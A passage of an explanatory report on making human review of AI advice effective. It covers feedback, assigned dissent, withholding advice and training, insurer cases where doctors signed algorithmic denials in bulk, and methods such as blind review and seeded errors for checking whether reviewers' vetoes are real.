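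This fits the idea that feedback teaches people how to use explanations, but the evidence comes from comparing different studies. None of the 74 varied the feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The pattern kept the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other known differences one at a time. In case-by-case data from three studies, people also learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from.

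The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues seems more favorable to explanations, since it links them to greater augmentation. The two results are compatible. An explanation can make people more accurate than they were alone by persuading them to follow a machine that outperforms them more often, without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The two analyses also cover different kinds of AI.

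Good feedback is hard to get where it is most needed. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests can learn the biopsy result within weeks, but she may not find out about a cancer she missed for two years. Judges also get feedback late, and it is one-sided because nobody can tell them which of the people they jailed would have behaved well. A judge who learned only from crimes by people on release would become stricter without becoming more accurate, as the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done.

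A hospital could avoid the wait for outcomes by having radiologists practise on old scans whose outcomes are already known. The scans would need to include cancers that both the software and earlier radiologists had missed, or the practice would teach radiologists to trust the software on the kinds of cancer it misses.

### Someone to argue the other side

A team could also appoint a devil's advocate, a colleague or a program whose job is to argue against the favoured answer. This ensures that the group hears an objection, but an assigned objection is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong than a sincere one.

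In the earlier example of a radiologist who is right 80% of the time and software that is right 90% of the time, the software is wrong in 80 of their 260 disagreements. Her sincere disagreement therefore raises the chance that the software is wrong from 10% to 31%. A devil's advocate objects in all 1,000 cases, so his objection alone leaves the chance at 10%. He can help only by making an argument good enough to expose a mistake. But he will be arguing against a correct answer in 900 cases, and if he is persuasive, some of those answers will change too.

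*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with human advocates, who often don't believe what they are arguing, risk becoming unpopular with powerful colleagues, and can't speak for someone who has kept a real objection private. Unpopularity doesn't harm a language model, so the researchers tried using one as the advocate.

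They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of four. Three people in each group played seniors and the fourth a junior. The seniors had instructions that favoured a safe choice, such as promoting the candidate with a proven record, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The seniors could also decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group held one discussion in an ordinary chat room and another with one of two kinds of help:

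- In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually as a question.
- In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages. It rephrased them and posted them as its own, so that the seniors couldn't tell whose objection they were reading.

Juniors found the discussion more pleasant with the counterarguments, rating the overall experience 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.79 without AI. One said that the AI's dissent made them feel less alone. But the private channel, which the researchers had expected to protect juniors better, lowered the experience rating to 2.92 and juniors' sense that it was safe to disagree from 4.25 to 3.17.

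One senior explained part of the problem: "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The channel hid who was objecting, but it also hid that a person in the room held the view. Juniors then watched the group dismiss their arguments. They also had to wait for the model's turn, so an objection could arrive after the conversation had moved on.

Seniors got their way in about 80% of the decisions. The tasks had no right answer, so this isn't necessarily bad, and the experiment measured how people felt about dissent rather than whether it improved decisions. Only 12 juniors used each kind of help, and their disagreement began with a role the researchers had given them. The result is a reason not to pass a worker's objection through a machine, but it is little evidence for or against using a machine as devil's advocate.

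Organisations can get sincere dissent more directly by asking a second person to judge the case without seeing the first answers. An independent answer from a second model would also be better evidence than one from a model told to disagree, provided the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Withholding some of the advice

Selective display can keep workers from following bad advice by not showing it to them. The software shows its advice in some cases and withholds it in others, ideally those where the advice would do more harm than good. This differs from learning to defer because the person decides every case, and the software only controls when she sees advice.

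To see when silence is better, write x for the share of a certain kind of case that only the machine gets right, and y for the share that only the person gets right. If she adopts right advice at rate a and resists wrong advice at rate r, showing the advice changes her accuracy by

x·a − y·(1 − r)

The physicians in the dermatology study adopted right advice 64% of the time and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. For people who respond to advice this way, the software should withhold its advice only if y, the share of cases where it is wrong and the person alone would be right, is more than about 1.8 times x, the share where it is right and the person alone would be wrong. For example, on mammograms with a scar from an operation the radiologist knows about, the software errs in 30% of cases and she errs in 10%. If their errors are unrelated, x is 7% and y is 27%, so showing the advice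 would lead to about five fewer correct decisions per 100 scans. On the very dense scans, she errs slightly more often than the software, so it should show its advice.

Withholding advice, like delegation, requires a system that can identify where it is weak. People may also misinterpret missing advice. If a radiologist takes an unmarked scan to be normal, for example, withholding advice could mislead her as badly as a wrong answer would. The screen should therefore state when the software has given no assessment, so that she can distinguish this from a scan on which it found nothing suspicious.

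Direct evidence that selective display works is thin. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one study in which withholding some recommendations reduced automation bias. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) examined how withholding some advice affects people's response to the rest. Participants made personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice every time, while others used a system that openly withheld advice on some decisions. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, and the advice was always appropriate, so the selective system's advice was no better than the other's.

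Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it came less often, while other participants tended to accept less. The self-described experts seem to have found it tiring to keep reconciling the AI's advice with their own opinions, and they could rest when it gave none. When the AI advised every time, they accepted less and less of its advice as the session went on, even though the advice was good.

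This probably matters outside the laboratory. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped taking account of AI output because dealing with it was so demanding. Showing fewer messages might keep such people paying attention. But the experiment contained no bad advice, so it can't show whether withholding advice made anyone more critical. It also suggests that people with little confidence in their expertise may respond to selective display by trusting the remaining advice less. Yet inexperienced readers have the most to gain from selective display, because they were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

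### Training and warnings

Training and warnings are popular partly because an organisation can add them without changing the software or the work, but their record is poor. The warning about racial disparities had little effect on crowdworkers who saw COMPAS scores, and planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The 96% figure in the heart-sound study was also a kind of instruction about how far to trust the machine, and nobody withdrew it when it became badly wrong.

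Training people to avoid thinking errors has had mixed results, even when no machine is involved. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children after learning about common errors and how to counter them. In another study, teaching medical students to use cognitive forcing didn't reduce their diagnostic errors. But a checklist improved medical students' decisions, perhaps because they didn't have to remember the lesson at the right moment. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical evidence that prompts at the time of a decision work better than teaching beforehand.

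Training can also make people follow advice more. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an intervention in which learning by observing others reduced people's biases and led them to take more advice. Such training would help clinicians who ignore good warnings, as many did in Kenya, but not a radiologist who already follows the software too readily. Before choosing a training course, a hospital needs to know which of these mistakes its staff are making.

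The most promising training probably teaches workers about the particular tool they use. Social workers in Colorado learned from examples that their risk score left out the current allegation, so they knew what they had to add. A general warning that AI can be wrong doesn't help workers identify which cases to look at again. The Colorado trial didn't test the training separately, though.

It is unclear how long any of these effects last. People in the tests with written cases knew they were solving a set of problems, and they may behave differently on an ordinary working day a year later. Self-described experts became less receptive to good advice within a single finance experiment, so an organisation shouldn't assume that attitudes measured just after a course will last. It would need to repeat the test after some months of normal work, with both right and wrong advice.

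The table compares the remedies, starting with those that have the most direct evidence on whether people used advice well:

| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Cost in time | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first or waiting | Several experiments with conflicting results | An extra judgement, or a wait such as 30 seconds, per case | Fell from 64% to 48% with meals; no improvement with heart sounds | Probably rose slightly with meals |
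| One recommendation instead of several options | One randomised experiment with six difficult cases | None | Physicians often adapted poor advice, but also adopted some of it | Unclear |
| Questions about assumptions | One experiment with writing tasks | A few questions per case | Fell | Unknown |
| Explanations with outcome feedback | Comparison across studies; no direct experiment | Little per case, but outcomes can take years | Not measured separately; joint results were better | Not measured separately |
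| Withholding some advice | One experiment using only good advice; one cited study of automation bias | Saves time | Probably falls if the system knows where it is weak | Fell among self-described experts; tended to rise among others |
| General training and warnings | Mixed, and often without machine advice | Seconds for a warning, hours for a course | Trained physicians still followed planted errors | Unclear; one kind of training increased advice-taking |
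| Assigned dissent | One experiment on how people felt, without right answers | A longer discussion | Unknown | Unknown, but could rise |

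## What makes a reviewer's veto real, and how can it be checked?

Training and better displays are wasted on a reviewer who has two seconds per case or a manager who punishes disagreement. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work on what oversight needs beyond a clinician's presence. In practice, a reviewer has a real veto only if she has:

- knowledge or information that the machine lacks
- enough time to use it
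- authority to refuse without a penalty
- a place in the process where her refusal still changes the outcome.

Each condition appears to have failed in well-documented cases from American health insurance. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents, former employees and pending lawsuits, and the insurers dispute it.

### Signing denials in batches

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. Software compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each illness. If the claim doesn't match the list, the software proposes a denial, and a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signs it. PxDx uses a fixed list rather than a prediction, but the director is in much the same position as someone reviewing a risk score.

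According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review in total. One director denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

Former employees said the directors didn't see patient records either. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". A director who had read about the pain might have corrected the software, but the billing codes alone gave directors no information that the software didn't already have.

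Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, the company says its directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It also says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

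The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), held that an algorithm's decision doesn't satisfy this promise just because a director "pushes the button". But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled their denials. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the remaining plaintiffs asked in October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

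Nobody opened the files because of the expense. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, so a proper review would have cost more than it saved. An insurer in that position could pay the claims, as Cigna had done before, or say openly that a rule denies them, rather than have a doctor sign denials in batches and make the rule look like a medical judgement.

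### Staying within 1% of the prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has a program called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after an illness or injury. Its customers include Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of America's public insurance for older people. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises what reporters at the health news site STAT found. naviHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours.

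Some employees who knew the patients argued that particular ones needed longer stays, but they lacked the authority to extend them. The company's physician reviewers had that authority but deferred to the algorithm. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, says employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that it applies Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company describes nH Predict as a care-support tool that helps guide recovery planning, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Patients' families sued in 2023. The case had not reached trial by September 2026, when the judge extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District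 of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

Another insurer's case shows how an effective review can come too late. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery. His insurer, Security Health Plan, wanted to stop paying for his nursing home after 16 days, exactly as long as naviHealth had predicted. He still needed help to get out of bed, so he stayed another week and paid $2,624. He lost two appeals, and the insurer agreed to pay only just before the third hearing. Drost got his money back, but a patient who couldn't pay would have had to leave, and a later ruling could not have made up for the missed week of care.

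### Who pays for a wrong override?

A reviewer also has to consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. Suppose overriding a correct output costs her B in blame, and following a wrong one costs her F. If she thinks the machine is wrong with probability p, she protects herself by overriding only when

p > B / (B + F)

If a reviewer gets the same blame for wrongly overriding the machine as for following a bad prediction, she overrides whenever she thinks the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful override brings nine times as much blame, she needs to be 90% sure the machine is wrong. A strict target like naviHealth's would be worse, because an extra week counts against the case manager even if the patient needed it. If that penalty is larger than the blame for following a bad prediction, she protects herself by never overriding, however sure she is that the machine is wrong.

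Judges in Kentucky seem to have faced a mild version of this, since a recommendation to release gave them cover if the defendant reoffended. Radiologists may face pressure to accept the machine's warnings. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. The mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on flags she thinks are false, because a needless follow-up scan is less likely to end in court than a missed abnormality.

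Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says nobody will stop a machine if doing so brings a penalty. But an organisation can't excuse every override, because some are careless. It could instead examine a random sample of followed recommendations as closely as it examines overrides, and judge both by what the reviewer could have known at the time. That requires good records. Knight says most health plans can show that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer saw. (Her company has an interest in that problem.)

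### Losing the ability to disagree

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and a supportive manager may lose the skill that her veto depends on. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and researchers looked for it in a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. They examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. The usual measure of a doctor's quality is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma.

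Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors did some colonoscopies with such software and some without after it was introduced. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without it, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the drop wasn't due to trainees who had never learned to work alone.

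The study had no group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

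Three months also seems short for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may still have been able to find adenomas but searched less carefully once they were used to the software marking them. Doctors could probably correct that habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill, but either problem would weaken a veto.

The result is a reason for doctors to do some cases unaided, which would keep them in practice and show the clinic whether they were getting worse. It isn't a good reason to stop using the software. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, software of this kind raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a bigger change than the drop in Poland.

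### Why override rates mislead

The easiest way to check a veto is to count how often reviewers use it. The count says very little by itself, as two invented departments show:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Good machine, careful reviewer | Poor machine, rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 6 | 8 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 4 | 2 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
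| Machine errors that get through | 4 | 92 |

Both departments override 1% of outputs. Setting a higher target would make matters worse, because the careful reviewer could meet it only by overturning correct outputs.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest monitoring overrides together with the time reviewers spend checking and how often they agree with wrong advice. Nobody can assess a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time can expose a fake review. But a long time doesn't confirm a real one, because a reviewer may leave a case open for ten minutes while doing something else.

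Appeals seem more informative because someone re-examines the decision, but they can't show how many denials are wrong when few patients appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* reports that, according to the lawsuit, about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Widespread claims that the algorithm has a "90% error rate" come from the first figure. Out of 100,000 denials, those figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to nearly 100%. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and a reversal can also result from information the first reviewer didn't have.

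Internal records would be better evidence of whether reviewers were free to refuse. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it trained staff, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who recommended care. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's records on the program. An auditor could ask any organisation for the same kinds of records.

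Without such records, outsiders have only an organisation's word that its reviewers' veto is real. Medicare began testing AI-assisted review of some treatments in six states in January 2026 and says licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued for records of how the programme works, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

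### A second reviewer who knows neither answer

An organisation can find errors that got through by sending a random sample of finished cases to a second reviewer who sees neither the machine's output nor the first reviewer's decision. If she saw them, she might just agree with them. The sample has to include cases that the first reviewer approved, because checking only overrides would miss every error the first reviewer let through.

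The second reviewer makes mistakes too, and they can outnumber the errors she is looking for. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 finished decisions are wrong and that she is right 95% of the time. She will disagree with about 5 wrong decisions and about 50 correct ones. The organisation therefore can't assume that a decision is wrong because she disagrees with it. It needs a panel, or later evidence such as a biopsy, to settle the disagreements. If she tends to miss the same errors as the first reviewer, the cases that both got wrong won't reach the panel.

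### Planting known errors

Blind review becomes very slow when the machine is good. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of the machine's errors a radiologist catches. The number of errors it needs to observe is roughly

n = 1.96² · c · (1 − c) / d²

where c is the catch rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. The number is largest when c is 50%, so that is a safe assumption before anyone has measured it. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the radiologist has to review about 9,600 ordinary cases to meet 96 errors. At 40 cases a day, that takes 240 working days, and somebody has to establish the right answer in all 9,600 cases to know which ones contained the errors. A margin of 5 points would take almost four years of working days.

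The hospital can avoid the wait by using seeded cases, which have known answers and look like normal work. Two seeded errors a day would provide 96 in 48 working days. Some airport X-ray scanners similarly add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County were a sort of accidental seeding.

Seeded cases are a good test of a reviewer's veto only if they resemble the machine's real errors. Hospitals often know about an error because somebody noticed it, and such errors are probably easier to catch than the rest. As with practice scans, the set should therefore include cancers that both the software and radiologists missed.

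Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. With two seeded errors added to 40 ordinary cases a day, errors make up almost 6% of the radiologist's work instead of 1%. Her measured catch rate may therefore be higher than her usual one. Seeding one error a day would reduce the problem but double the length of the test. The hospital can find out how often she wrongly overturns correct outputs by checking her overrides. It doesn't need to seed correct outputs, because she sees plenty in her ordinary work.

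The method requires some deception, since it fails if staff can recognise the tests. The hospital can at least tell them beforehand that it plants cases, without saying which, and explain how it will use the results. If it punishes every miss, radiologists may flag anything doubtful, which would improve their test scores but cause more patients to be recalled needlessly. Two extra cases a day also add 5% to the workload. Unless the hospital provides time for them, real patients will wait longer or get less attention.

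The hospital should never falsify the machine's output for a patient who is awaiting a decision, because if the reviewer misses the planted error, the patient gets the wrong decision. It should plant errors in separate copies of old cases and block those copies from triggering letters, bookings or payments. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to dismiss an alarming case as "probably a test". The software can tell them whether a case was a test as soon as they have decided it, which gives them feedback they would rarely get otherwise.

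### Following reviewers over months

A reviewer who catches most seeded errors in her first month may not do so in her twelfth. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts kept coming. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

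They define four effects that a trial should measure. Suppose similar radiologists have had different experience with some software, and we compare how often they are right today (the numbers are invented):

| Experience with the software | Right today |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it today for the first time | 88% |
| Has had it all year | 84% |
| Had it all year and loses it today | 75% |

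The immediate effect is the 8-point gain on first use. The habituation effect is the 4 points lost as people get used to the software. Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 4 points over never having the software. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the software with people who never had it, and here it is a loss of 5 points. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

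Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. It randomly assigns some reviewers to have the software throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop using it on staggered dates, so on any given date researchers can compare people with different histories of using it. The colonoscopy study lacked such a comparison. If some doctors had never received the software, a general rise in workload should have affected them as well.

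The common alternative is to randomise each case, so that the same reviewer has the software for some cases and not for others. This can mislead if using the software changes how she works without it. In the example, after a year of mixed use, a trial might show roughly 86% with the software and 77% without it, a gain of 9 points, when the software adds much less. The Dane County trial randomised by case. Imai and colleagues checked whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the check may have been too weak to detect an effect.

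Wang and Baiocchi's design splits reviewers into many small groups, which makes the estimates less precise, and they have tested it only in simulations. It also assumes that the software stays the same and that reviewers don't influence each other, but vendors release updates and colleagues in a clinic talk. A hospital with six radiologists would have to join with others to run such a trial. On its own, it could give them the same kind of unaided test every few months, but, as in Poland, it might not be able to tell whether the software caused a decline.
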